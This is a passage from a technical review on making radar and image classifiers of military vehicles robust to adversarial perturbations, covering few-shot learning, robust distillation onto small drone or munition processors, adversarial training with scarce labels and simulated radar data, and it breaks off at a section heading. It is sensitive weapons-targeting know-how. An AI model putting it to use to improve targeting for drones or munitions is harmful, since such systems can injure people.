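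Meta-learning is still used for other kinds of tasks. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) applies it to radio signals, building each practice task around a different attack so that a classifier can adapt to a new attack from a few examples.

### From bird species to vehicle types

Vehicle types look more alike than the classes of miniImageNet, which makes them harder to separate but might let more of the training carry over to new types. The closest comparable experiment on photographs uses CUB, which has 200 bird species with about 59 images each. After training on 100 species, the calibrated-centroid method of Subramanya and Pirsiavash reached a standard accuracy of 71.51% and a robust accuracy of 44.33% on new species with five images each. Both are about 10 points higher than on miniImageNet, although the training species had about 5,900 images in total, compared with 38,400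 for the miniImageNet training classes.

The result is encouraging for vehicles, but five species chosen at random may include a hummingbird and an albatross, and telling a T-72 from a T-62 is more like telling two sparrows apart. Training a backbone to separate tanks from trucks does not require it to keep the details that distinguish two tanks, and robust training discards faint details anyway. The base classes would therefore have to include several similar tanks.

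Public radar data offers few base classes. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) trained on six MSTAR classes and drew four of them for each task, which allows only 15 combinations. The 40 vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR would allow 658,008 combinations of five, but all 40 types are civilian.

The 5-way tests also leave out the base classes as possible answers. A military classifier must also distinguish the new vehicle from the well-imaged ones, and calibration could make this harder. If the two nearest base classes are the T-72 and the T-62, those two tanks make up two thirds of the new tank's centroid. Even without calibration, Shaya's network assigned most images of the poorly covered classes to better-covered ones.

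Benchmarks draw the support images at random from the whole class, whereas five images of a rare vehicle may all come from one pass of the sensor. This matters because a network may separate images of the same vehicle into different groups. In *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification* (2025), a network trained without images of military vehicles placed the MSTAR images of some types, such as the ZIL-131 truck, in one group, but split those of the 2S1 howitzer and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun into several. Suppose a vehicle's images form four equal groups, one for each range of headings. Five random images would have a 76% chance of including any given group. Five images from a single heading would all fall in one group, and more images from that heading would not cover the other three.

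An average over many tasks is also a poor guide to accuracy on one vehicle. For the birds, the 95% interval of ±0.69 points over 1,000 tasks implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between tasks. Some of that variation comes from the small number of query images in each task, but a military with one particular set of vehicles could easily get a robust accuracy of 33% or 55% instead of 44%.

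### Few-shot studies on radar images

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey, notes that speckle and variation between targets make it easy to overfit to a few radar images. Standard accuracy can still be high. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) used a backbone trained without labels, mostly on images of ships, and reached about 90% on all ten MSTAR classes with about 25 labeled images of each. It used the standard MSTAR test, in which the depression angle changes by only 2°.

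*Global in Local* (2023) also tested larger changes in depression angle and different configurations and versions of the vehicles. These tests are closer to what a military needs, but they don't include perturbations computed to cause errors. *FACTUAL* (2024) trains radar classifiers against such perturbations, but it is a general method, not a few-shot one. No few-shot study on radar images appears to have measured robust accuracy.

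### Where the labels have to come from

A miniImageNet task with five new classes needs 25 labels for those classes and 38,400 for the base classes. Few-shot learning thus removes most of the labeling for the rare vehicle, but the data that robustness requires must then come from other vehicles. If the T-72 were the new class in the common MSTAR experiment, the other nine classes would supply at most about 2,700 training images, showing a single vehicle per class. Robust pretraining on unlabeled images could reduce the number of base labels needed, but it would still require images of similar vehicles from the same kind of sensor.

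A military may be able to gather better training data than these public datasets provide. It can image its own tanks, trucks and artillery from every side and at many depression angles, with known labels, and use them as base classes. This would help most with foreign vehicles that resemble its own, and least with an unusual design seen once from a single direction.

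## Passing robustness from large models to small ones

A military can train a large robust classifier in a data center, but a drone or munition has to run its classifier on a small, low-power processor, often without a radio link to a larger computer. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher" network. On CIFAR-10, distillation has raised the robust accuracy of small networks by a few percentage points, but some of the most robust teachers have produced the least robust students.

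### Why small networks gain less

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) compared the size and computation of three common designs in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. WideResNet-34-10, often used as the teacher, has 46.2 million weights and needs 13.3 billion multiply-add operations to classify one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights and needs 1.1 billion operations. MobileNetV2, designed for phones, has 2.3 million weights and needs 187 million operations.

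A 128 × 128 image has 16 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 image and would take roughly 16 times as many operations to classify. At the larger size, classifying one candidate vehicle per frame at 30 frames per second would take about 6.4 trillion operations per second with the WideResNet and about 90 billion with MobileNetV2.

Small networks can classify unperturbed images accurately. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), ordinary training gave MobileNetV2 a standard accuracy of 92.95% on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 94.65%. Robust training requires more capacity because the decision boundary has to separate every allowed perturbation of the training images as well as the images themselves. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, and a boundary that winds between the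 boxes takes more weights to represent.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, measured this limit image by image. They trained 60 networks of each design, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds, and tested each network at its most robust checkpoint. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, there were 8,979 that no MobileNetV2 network learned, 5,217 that no ResNet-18 network learned and 1,559 that no WideResNet-34-10 network learned. Wrong labels can't explain most of these failures, because most of the images that ResNet-18 never learned were learned by at least some of the larger networks.

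### Matching a robust teacher

A teacher's soft label for a T-72 image might be 70% "T-72", 20% "BMP-2" and 10% for the trucks. The 20% shows that this view of the tank looks somewhat like a BMP-2, which the hard label of 100% "T-72" leaves out.

Training a student to match a teacher's soft labels on unaltered images transfers robustness unreliably. When Goldblum's team distilled a robust ResNet-18 into MobileNetV2 this way, the teacher's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 44.46% and the student's was 38.21%. A WideResNet teacher with slightly higher accuracy, 45.75%, produced a student with only 5.46%.

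Their own method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), attacks the student during training:

min over θ of E [ α t² · KL( S(x + δ), T(x) ) + (1 − α) · L( S(x), y ) ]

S and T are the student's and teacher's lists of probabilities, and KL measures how far apart they are. δ is the perturbation within the budget that most raises the student's ordinary loss. The student is therefore trained to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered image.

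The temperature t divides the scores before the network turns them into probabilities. If the only two scores are 4.1 for "T-72" and 2.9 for "BMP-2", the probabilities are 77% and 23%. At t = 30, the setting for CIFAR-10, they are 51% and 49%. The factor t² compensates for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. The weight α is usually 1, which removes the second term, so the human label y is used only to compute the attack.

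Using a WideResNet teacher trained with TRADES, ARD gave MobileNetV2 50.42% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.90% for adversarial training alone. Each method took about 41 hours on one graphics processor. On CIFAR-100, ARD raised accuracy under PGD from 22.80% to 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%.

### Three changes to the method

Zi and colleagues replaced the remaining hard labels with the teacher's probabilities, both in the loss and in the attack. Their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), needs no human labels once the teacher exists, but the teacher has to be robust. A ResNet-18 student reached 51.49% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with soft labels from a robust teacher, and 42.87% with soft labels from an ordinary one.

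Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, noticed that the teacher misclassifies more and more of the student's attacked images as training goes on. The student's attacks get harder, and the teacher never trained on them. In their method, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), the student also learns to match its own answer for the unaltered image. That second target has a weight of

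1 − p^β

where p is the probability that the teacher gives the correct class on the attacked image. With β = 0.1, as in their main experiments, the weight is 0.07 when p is 50% and still only 0.37 when p is 1%, so the teacher keeps most of its influence.

*Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changes the attack used in training. Its method, AdaAD, searches for the perturbation at which student and teacher disagree most, then trains the student to match the teacher's prediction on the perturbed image. The student can then learn how the teacher's predictions change around an image, whereas ARD and RSLAD push the student toward one fixed prediction throughout that neighborhood. AdaAD requires an extra gradient computation through the large teacher at every attack step.

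Huang and colleagues also reran the earlier methods with the same teachers on CIFAR-10. The table gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. AdaIAD combines AdaAD with IAD. WideResNet-34-20 is twice as wide as WideResNet-34-10, so it has about four times as many weights (roughly 185 million).

| Method | ResNet-18 student (11.2 million weights), WideResNet-34-10 teacher | ResNet-18 student, WideResNet-34-20 teacher | MobileNetV2 student (2.3 million weights), WideResNet-34-10 teacher | MobileNetV2 student, WideResNet-34-20 teacher |
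|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 87.2% / 51.8% | 86.0% / 57.7% | 87.2% / 51.8% | 86.0% / 57.7% |
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 83.0% / 47.7% | 83.0% / 47.7% | 77.5% / 44.6% | 77.5% / 44.6% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 83.0% / 49.2% | 83.0% / 49.2% | 79.8% / 45.7% | 79.8% / 45.7% |
| ARD | 84.0% / 48.6% | 84.0% / 48.1% | 84.6% / 46.5% | 79.6% / 44.0% |
| IAD | 83.2% / 48.8% | 84.7% / 49.9% | 82.1% / 45.7% | 83.3% / 47.1% |
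| RSLAD | 83.6% / 48.5% | 83.5% / 48.7% | 83.2% / 47.2% | 81.1% / 46.8% |
| AdaAD | 86.8% / 50.1% | 85.6% / 51.4% | 86.8% / 48.0% | 83.8% / 47.7% |
| AdaIAD | 87.1% / 50.7% | 85.0% / 53.0% | 85.7% / 46.0% | 84.6% / 49.3% |

For ResNet-18, ARD and RSLAD did no better than TRADES, which uses no teacher, and the best distilled network beat TRADES by less than 4 points. The training recipe may matter as much as the choice of method, because Zi and colleagues got about 3 points more from RSLAD when they used their own teacher and trained for 300 epochs instead of 200.

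AdaAD also works with larger perturbations during training. With a training budget of 32/255, its ResNet-18 student reached 54.23% at the usual test budget of 8/255, while the other methods fell below 40%. That 2023 score is higher than the best result in Lee and Chung's 2026 comparison of five methods, 52.73%, although the training settings differ. The 52.73% came from the method in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023), which also trains the student to match how the teacher's output changes with the input.

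### When a more robust teacher makes a worse student

Zi and colleagues distilled ResNet-18 from six teachers of increasing size and found that the student's robust accuracy rose, peaked with WideResNet-34-10 and then fell. They concluded that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to imitate. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, showed that size can't be the whole explanation. They used RSLAD to distill ResNet-18 from public robust networks:

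| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's drop from best to last checkpoint (points, PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, itself trained by distillation | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |

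The smallest teacher produced the worst student. The two teachers with poor students gave very confident answers even on images that the student's attack had altered. To test whether confidence was the cause, Lee and Chung mixed the true label into the 64.20% teacher's soft labels. The more of the true label they added, the more the student's answers under attack varied from one training sample to another, and greater variation accompanied more robust overfitting. This is good evidence that confidence is harmful, because the teacher and the images stayed the same.

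Their 2026 paper proposes a mechanism based on the images that a small network cannot learn robustly. Suppose a tree half hides a T-72, and a large teacher identifies the tank with 99% confidence from the spacing of its road wheels. A student too small to represent that feature can match the teacher's output only by memorizing something peculiar to this image, such as its speckle. The student then also reacts to speckle-like patterns in other images, which an opponent can exploit.

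With two classes, let z be the student's score for the correct class and q the teacher's probability for it. The slope of the loss is

σ(z) − q

where σ turns the score into a probability. A student with no usable evidence has z = 0 and a probability of 50%. If q is 99%, the slope is −0.49, and training keeps pushing the score up by whatever means the network has. If q is 50%, the slope is zero and there is nothing to gain from memorizing.

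To prove that this can ruin a student's robustness, Lee and Chung constructed images in which one patch contains a feature that the student either can or can't learn, and the other patches contain random noise. The student always learns the learnable feature. With hard labels or a confident teacher, it also memorizes the noise of at least one unlearnable image, even if the training set has only a handful of them. Its robust error on new images with the learnable feature is then about 50% or more, no better than guessing. If the teacher is undecided on the unlearnable images, the robust error approaches zero.

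The proof requires strong conditions. The feature must be stronger than the perturbation budget, training must last long enough for memorization, and the patches must be far larger than vehicle images allow, as in the proof of benign overfitting. The proof also assumes that the student cannot use the second feature, rather than deriving this from the student's size.

During training, the attack changes only the patch with the feature, but at test time the attacker can also change the noise patches. Training therefore never includes the attack that defeats the student. The theorem may exaggerate the damage, because PGD training on real images perturbs every pixel.

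The experiments on photographs support the mechanism without those assumptions. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images in a training set with unlearnable ones. As the share grew, robust test accuracy fell further in adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but it stayed stable with an uncertain teacher. They then compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The confident teacher was the network that Gowal and colleagues had trained with 100 million generated images. Its average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) on the unlearnable images was 0.059, about the same as putting 99% probability on one class. The other teacher's was 1.882, equivalent to splitting the probability evenly among six or seven classes.

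| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 66.1% | 57.7% |
| ARD student | 40.1% | 49.6% |
| IAD student | 40.5% | 48.7% |
| RSLAD student | 38.4% | 49.9% |
| AdaAD student | 40.5% | 52.1% |
| Gradient-matching student | 43.9% | 52.7% |

The students' standard accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, so it did not reflect poor robustness. IAD helped little with the confident teacher, probably because it gives the teacher the most weight where the teacher assigns a high probability to the correct class.

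The two teachers also differ in training data and method, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of confidence. Softening every label equally isn't enough either. When Zi and colleagues trained a student on uniformly smoothed labels, its robust accuracy fell from 47.88% at the best checkpoint to 43.92% at the last. With a robust teacher's labels, it fell only from 51.49% to 51.32%. This fits the claim that labels have to be uncertain on the right images.

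A developer can check a teacher before using it. Lee and Chung train one model with ordinary adversarial training, collect the training images it gets wrong at its most robust checkpoint, and measure the entropy of the teacher's predictions on those images under attack. Among public robust networks, teachers with higher entropy tended to have more robust students, while teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to have less robust ones. With 200 images per class, the check might rest on a few dozen per class, and finding the most robust checkpoint would still require validation images.

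### Pruning and quantization

A developer can also shrink an existing robust network by pruning, which removes weights, or by quantization, which stores them with fewer bits. Goldblum's team pointed out in 2019 that pruning leaves the number of layers unchanged and may not make the network faster. They noted that quantization saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of operations, although some processors run low-precision operations faster. They also noted that the developers of one quantization method designed for robustness had not tested it against strong attacks. Distillation into MobileNetV2 cut the number of operations to 1.4% of the WideResNet's.

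These operation counts don't measure speed on drone hardware, which also depends on memory access and the processor's design. The distillation experiments all used photographs, so the few points gained on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to radar or thermal images.

### Whether soft labels can replace missing images

A student learns to match the teacher's outputs only on its own training images and within a small distance of them. If none of those images shows a T-72 from behind, the student gets no soft labels for that view. In the experiments with distillation on unaltered images, random crops and flips raised MobileNetV2's robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%, which suggests that the student benefits from having more images on which to copy the teacher.

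Soft labels do add something when teacher and student have the same design and the same training images. Zhu and colleagues tested this with IAD, measuring robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Network and teacher's training method | CIFAR-10, teacher | CIFAR-10, student | CIFAR-100, teacher | CIFAR-100, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 46.70% | 48.66% | 21.55% | 23.66% |
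| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.47% | 50.17% | 23.46% | 25.84% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 50.37% | 52.11% | 27.46% | 28.39% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 52.00% | 52.68% | 26.53% | 28.63% |

The gains are between 0.7 and 2.4 points. CIFAR-100 is the closer of the two datasets to a small vehicle set because it has fewer images per class, though it is still far larger overall. Prach and Lampert, using different networks and a different budget, measured a gain of about 5 points per doubling of the training set. At that rate, the gains here are equivalent to less than half a doubling.

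Simply making the teacher larger adds little to the student's robustness. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, AdaIAD gave a ResNet-18 student a robust accuracy of 50.19% with another ResNet-18 as its teacher and 50.74% with a WideResNet-34-10, which has four times as many weights.

With 200 images per class, a large teacher could memorize its training set and become so confident on every image that its soft labels would be almost the same as hard ones. Lee and Chung demonstrated the risk in their 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10, where a teacher taken from the end of training worsened robust overfitting in a student of the same design. The same teacher network taken from its most robust epoch reduced the overfitting.

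A teacher trained on more data may have learned things that the student's images don't show, but these may not reach the student. The networks trained on millions of generated images were among the worst teachers. Extra data would probably help more if the teacher labeled additional images for the student. RSLAD allows this because it needs no human labels, and robust self-training has already worked in a similar way, with an ordinary classifier supplying the labels.

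It is simpler for a military with images of many T-72s to train the small network on those images directly. Distillation becomes useful when the military can release a model from a secure system but not the images. A partner could then train its own small network on local unlabeled footage, using the shared model as the teacher.

Researchers could use MSTAR's eleven T-72s to test directly whether a teacher can pass on what it learned from other vehicles. They could train one teacher on a single T-72 and another on ten, then distill each into a separate small network of the same design, using only images of the single tank. If the second teacher's student has higher robust accuracy on the eleventh T-72, soft labels can replace at least some of the missing images.

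## Adversarial training on radar images of vehicles with few labels

Only one published experiment appears to have varied the number of labels while training radar classifiers against attacks. Cutting the labels to a tenth lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy on unattacked images from 86% to 43%. The experiment's figures for accuracy under attack are less reliable, because the attacks targeted a different network.

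### Nine networks without a defense

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition*, used the common ten-class MSTAR experiment, with 2,747 training images at a depression angle of 17° and test images at 15°. They first trained nine networks without any defense. Standard accuracy ranged from 95.01% to 99.79%, but no network scored above 2.31% under PGD at 8/255. A-ConvNet, the most accurate of the nine without an attack, scored lowest under attack, at 0.12%.

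Much smaller changes were enough to defeat MobileNet and ShuffleNet, the networks built for phones. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, or about half a brightness level per pixel if spread evenly, these two scored about 10%, while the other seven networks scored between 48% and 72%.

Xu and colleagues tested defenses on ResNet18, one of the nine networks. Adversarial training cut its standard accuracy from 97.65% to 86.23%, and TRADES cut it to 90.85%.

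### Pretraining that needs no labels

Their own defense, unsupervised adversarial contrastive learning (UACL), starts without labels. It trains a network to give an attacked image the same features that a slowly changing copy of the network gives to the unattacked image:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ within ε of x of ‖ q(x′) − f(t(x)) ‖² ]

Here q is the network in training, θ are its weights, and f is the slow copy, which moves 1% of the way toward q after each update. The function t randomly crops, flips, blurs or recolors the image. Both feature vectors are scaled to length 1. The attack doesn't use the label y, so it tries to change the features rather than cause a wrong answer.

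The network then learns to name the vehicles from labeled images. This second stage uses ordinary training on unaltered images, and all the weights can change.

Two earlier methods, RoCL and ACL, also pretrain on attacked images without labels, but unlike UACL, they push the features of different images apart. On one graphics card, 200 epochs of pretraining took 17.5 hours with UACL, 25.0 with RoCL and 29.2 with ACL.

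### Keeping a tenth of the labels

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10% of the labeled data, or about 27 images per class. The table gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under PGD at two budgets.

| Training method | All labels: standard | 8/255 | 16/255 | 10% of labels: standard | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.65% | 2.02% | 1.86% | 77.15% | 2.02% | 2.02% |
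| Adversarial training | 86.23% | 79.13% | 69.98% | 42.76% | 42.64% | 42.72% |
| TRADES | 90.85% | 80.87% | 66.02% | 40.87% | 37.77% | 37.90% |
| Fast adversarial training | 86.02% | 84.41% | 82.06% | 41.24% | 40.99% | 41.03% |
| RoCL | 92.43% | 80.73% | 65.40% | 63.42% | 62.02% | 61.77% |
| ACL | 95.34% | 74.43% | 51.88% | 68.20% | 47.90% | 45.18% |
| UACL | 95.09% | 80.92% | 60.74% | 64.45% | 62.35% | 61.28% |

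With 90% fewer labels, standard accuracy fell by 20 points under ordinary training and by 43 points under adversarial training. Both drops were measured without an attack, so the choice of attack can't have distorted them. Robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy, so it was at most 42.76% for the adversarially trained network with a tenth of the labels.

Part of this loss may come from too little training rather than too few labels. Xu and colleagues trained every supervised network for 100 epochs in batches of 16. This gave about 17,000 weight updates with all the images but only about 1,800 with a tenth of them. Prach and Lampert avoided this problem by training for more epochs on smaller sets.

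Better methods for small training sets also exist. In *Causal SAR ATR with Limited Data via Dual Invariance* (2023), standard accuracy on MSTAR was above 96% with 20 images per class and above 99% with more than 60. *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification* reached 95.9% with ten images per class after pretraining on other data. Xu and colleagues' ordinary network reached only 77.15% with about 27, so their adversarially trained networks probably performed well below what is possible with that many labels.

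The contrastive methods kept 21 to 25 points more standard accuracy than adversarial training did. However, Xu and colleagues do not state whether pretraining used all 2,747 images without their labels or only the labeled tenth. If it used all of them, the contrastive networks were trained on ten times as many images of each vehicle, and a fair comparison would be with a method that also uses the unlabeled images, such as robust self-training. The ordinary classifier, which was 77% accurate, could have supplied the pseudo-labels, and on CIFAR-10 a 23% error rate in such labels did little harm.

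The experiment is also easier than the military problem. If the labeled tenth was chosen at random, its 27 images of a vehicle would be spread all the way around it, about 13° apart on average. The images of a rarely seen vehicle might all come from one side.

### Attacks on the wrong network

Xu and colleagues say they computed all their adversarial images against the standard classifier to keep the measurements uniform. The defended networks were therefore tested on perturbations designed for an undefended one. Their scores measure how well an attack transfers between networks and probably overestimate robust accuracy.

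The simplified tank classifier from the beginning shows how large the difference can be. Its lead for "T-72" over "BMP-2" is 1.2, and an attack that pushes all 16,384 pixels in the harmful direction lowers the lead by 5.1. Suppose a defended network has the same lead and weights of the same size, but shares the undefended network's harmful direction at only 55% of the pixels. An attack transferred from the undefended network then lowers the lead at those pixels and raises it at the other 45%, for a net drop of only 0.5. The image counts as robust, although an attack computed for the defended network would lower the lead by 5.1.

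The table has signs of this problem. With a tenth of the labels, adversarial training and TRADES both scored slightly higher at 16/255 than at 8/255, although true robust accuracy can't rise as the allowed perturbation grows. In the same paper's tests on ship images, fast adversarial training scored 59.30% without an attack and 60.47% with one.

A direct attack would compute its gradients on the defended network after the last stage of training. It would test whether harmful perturbations within the budget can still be found, whereas the transferred attack tests only whether one set of old perturbations still works. The score under the transferred attack applies to an opponent who has no copy of the classifier and attacks an undefended stand-in. But the defense is public, so that opponent could train a defended stand-in instead.

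UACL's scores are more doubtful than those of adversarial training because its final stage doesn't train against attacks and may undo the robustness from pretraining. SimCLR and BYOL, two ordinary pretraining methods that don't train against attacks either, scored 22.93% and 29.15% at 8/255, compared with 2.02% for the undefended network. Some of UACL's score may likewise come from its weights being different from those of the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, networks with similar pretraining had little robustness once they had learned the labels. With a tenth of the labels, UACL's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from near zero to 62%.

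### Direct attacks with all the labels

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, did attack their defended networks directly. They trained three networks on the same 2,747 MSTAR images with ten steps of PGD and tested them with twenty, at 8/255. (Their main aim was to shrink robust networks for special-purpose chips.)

| Network | Size | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under direct PGD |
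|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Stream | 1.0 MB | 94.76% | 83.79% |
| Attn-CNN | 2.0 MB | 97.57% | 75.71% |
| AlexNet | 228 MB | 92.29% | 75.42% |

These scores are close to the 79.13% that Xu and colleagues measured for adversarial training with a transferred attack, so their figure may be roughly right, though AutoAttack would probably lower all three. The two studies suggest that cutting the labels to a tenth lowers robust accuracy from about 75% or more to at most 43%. This comparison is rough because the networks and training settings differ.

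The smallest of the three networks was the most robust, although small networks did worse in the CIFAR-10 experiments. With under 300 images per class, a small network's limited ability to memorize could be an advantage, but the networks also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

All three scores are far above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored under twenty steps of PGD at the same budget. That does not mean radar images are inherently easier to defend, because the MSTAR test images show the same individual vehicles as the training images, from an angle 2° lower. How much an 8/255 budget changes the radar signal also depends on how the researchers convert echo strength to brightness.

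The same training did much worse on a harder set of ship images. With 500 training images in five classes, Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured standard accuracies of 45% to 55% and accuracies of 39% to 42% under direct PGD. The ship set has fewer images per class than MSTAR, but its classes are also very uneven in size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having fewer labels.

### Later defenses and other kinds of change

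*FACTUAL* adds labels to the pretraining. It pulls together the features of all images of the same vehicle type, attacked or not, rather than matching each image only with its own altered copies. Its final stage also trains on attacked images, unlike UACL's. A ResNet50 trained this way reached 99.7% standard accuracy and 89.6% accuracy under PGD.

The 89.6% may be another transfer score, because the researchers followed Xu and colleagues' settings for this comparison. The comparison also wrongly lists adversarial training at 60.47%, which is Xu and colleagues' result for ships. Using their MSTAR result of 79.13% shrinks FACTUAL's advantage from 29 points to 10, and some of that could come from the larger network. FACTUAL doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because both stages require a label for every image. Its 27,000 training images are random crops from the usual 2,747.

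Some newer defenses act when the classifier is in use. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) generates views of the vehicle from other angles and classifies those. With ten views, accuracy was 94.72% without an attack and 94.18% under PGD with a budget of 0.005. The same attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is about a sixth of 8/255. One would also expect such a small drop if the attack targeted only the undefended classifier. An attack on the whole defense would have to account for the view generator too.

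*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) describes another defense, which achieves over 90% accuracy on MSTAR against weak perturbations and over 60% against stronger ones.

Robustness to pixel changes may not carry over to changes that look like radar echoes. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tested perturbations that resemble extra scatterers, the parts of an object that return a strong echo. Training against the usual pixel changes gave almost no protection against them. A military could therefore collect enough labels for high robust accuracy at 8/255 and still have a classifier that fails against scatterer-like perturbations.

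### The missing curve

No study appears to have measured how robust accuracy on vehicles changes with the number of labeled images per class. *Causal SAR ATR with Limited Data via Dual Invariance* reports standard accuracy on MSTAR for training sets of 2 to 200 images per class. Xu and colleagues provide two data points for accuracy under attack, both from transferred attacks. No adversarial study appears to have used ATRNet-STAR, the larger dataset of civilian vehicles.

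The gap may reflect the field's priorities. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning* (Arun, Soni and Raj, 2026) reviewed studies from 2016 to 2025 and concluded that progress depends on defenses that are certified, are based on radar physics and require little computation. Its conclusion does not mention the number of labels.

An experiment to draw the curve could run as follows:

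1. Draw training sets of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 labeled images per class, with several random draws of each size. Count any validation images as part of the set.
2. Train the same network on each set with ordinary and with adversarial training, using the same number of weight updates at every size.
3. Attack each finished network directly with AutoAttack, at several budgets.
4. Plot standard accuracy for the ordinary networks and robust accuracy for the adversarially trained ones against the number of images.

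The horizontal distance between the two curves is how many more labels robustness requires. If ordinary training reached 80% standard accuracy with 20 images per class and adversarial training reached 80% robust accuracy with 160, robustness at that level would take eight times as many labels. Repeating the experiment with UACL or robust self-training would show how many labels each method replaces. Also testing the same networks with a transferred attack would show how far Xu and colleagues' scores are from the true ones.

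ATRNet-STAR is just large enough for the experiment. It has about 2,430 images per vehicle type, but only roughly 300 different views of each type if the experiment uses a single frequency band and polarization. The main test would have to use the same scenes as the training set, at new angles, because standard accuracy on new scenes is too low to leave much robust accuracy to measure.

The researchers should also repeat the test with the background removed, especially for pretrained networks. Shaya found that SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar images, relied on the background more than a network pretrained on photographs did.

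A second version should make only one class scarce. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* describes real radar collections as dominated by common targets, which biases classifiers toward them. Xu and colleagues apparently cut every class equally, so their result doesn't reflect this bias.

Every label would still count equally on the curve, whether the labels come from one vehicle or many. The split of MSTAR's T-72s suggested for distillation would also test whether that difference matters. One model would train on 200 images of a single tank and another on 20 images of each of ten tanks, and both would then face a direct attack on images of the eleventh.

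## From simulated to measured sensor data

A military that has no radar images of a vehicle can simulate them from a 3D model. Networks trained only on simulated images have reached a standard accuracy of almost 88% on MSTAR's measured images. Adversarial training contributed to this accuracy, but nobody appears to have tested whether these networks withstand attacks on measured images.

### How a simulator computes a radar image

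The 3D model is a mesh of flat facets, each with a material that determines how strongly it reflects radar waves. The user also chooses the vehicle's heading, the depression angle and the ground surface. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares two programs that calculate the echoes differently. Salsa sends thin rays at the vehicle, follows each one through up to five bounces and adds up what returns to the radar. MOCEM, developed for the French defense ministry, searches the mesh for shapes that give strong echoes, such as flat plates and corners where surfaces meet at right angles, and calculates each echo with a formula. Both methods are approximations, and programs that solve the full wave equations are more exact but too slow for large training sets.

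The simulator then places the echoes on a grid, blurs the result to the sensor's resolution and adds thermal noise. A real radar sends hundreds or thousands of pulses along its path. To save time, Salsa and MOCEM calculate the echoes only from the middle of that path, so they leave out changes along the way, such as part of the vehicle gradually passing into shadow.

In 2022, the simulator MOCEM took two weeks on two ordinary computers to produce 21,600 images, covering ten vehicle types at 720 headings and three depression angles. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Salsa now produces the same number, each with a correct label, in under ten minutes on one graphics card.

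### Where simulated images go wrong

For *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models trained on Full Synthetic MOCEM data*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) took their 3D models from the internet, as a developer without access to the vehicle might have to, and compared them with the vehicles in MSTAR. The model of the D7 bulldozer was 30 cm too long and had its blade raised, while the real one's blade rested on the ground. The T-72 model lacked a fuel barrel, and its turret pointed the wrong way for some of the measured tanks. The ZIL-131 truck model was 40 cm too long and had no front winch. The model of the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun included a wooden log with the reflectivity of metal.

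Much smaller errors can change a radar image. At a wavelength of 3 cm, moving a plate 0.75 cm toward the radar shortens the round trip by half a wavelength, which reverses the phase of the echo. If that echo was in phase with another of equal strength in the same pixel, the two now cancel and a bright point disappears.

The ground causes errors too, because some radar waves bounce between it and the vehicle. To study this, the Salsa team simulated each of its 21,600 views on 30 rough surfaces. Ignoring differences between surfaces during training could lower accuracy on MSTAR by more than 4 points. Training on all 648,000 images gave 87% accuracy, compared with 86% for the original set.

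SAMPLE's simulated images avoid many of these errors because its developers used notes and photographs from the measurements to match the 3D models to the actual vehicles. They also shifted each measured image to line up with the matching simulated image. A classifier in the field could not do this, because finding the matching image requires knowing which vehicle the measured image shows.

### Two different claims about adversarial training

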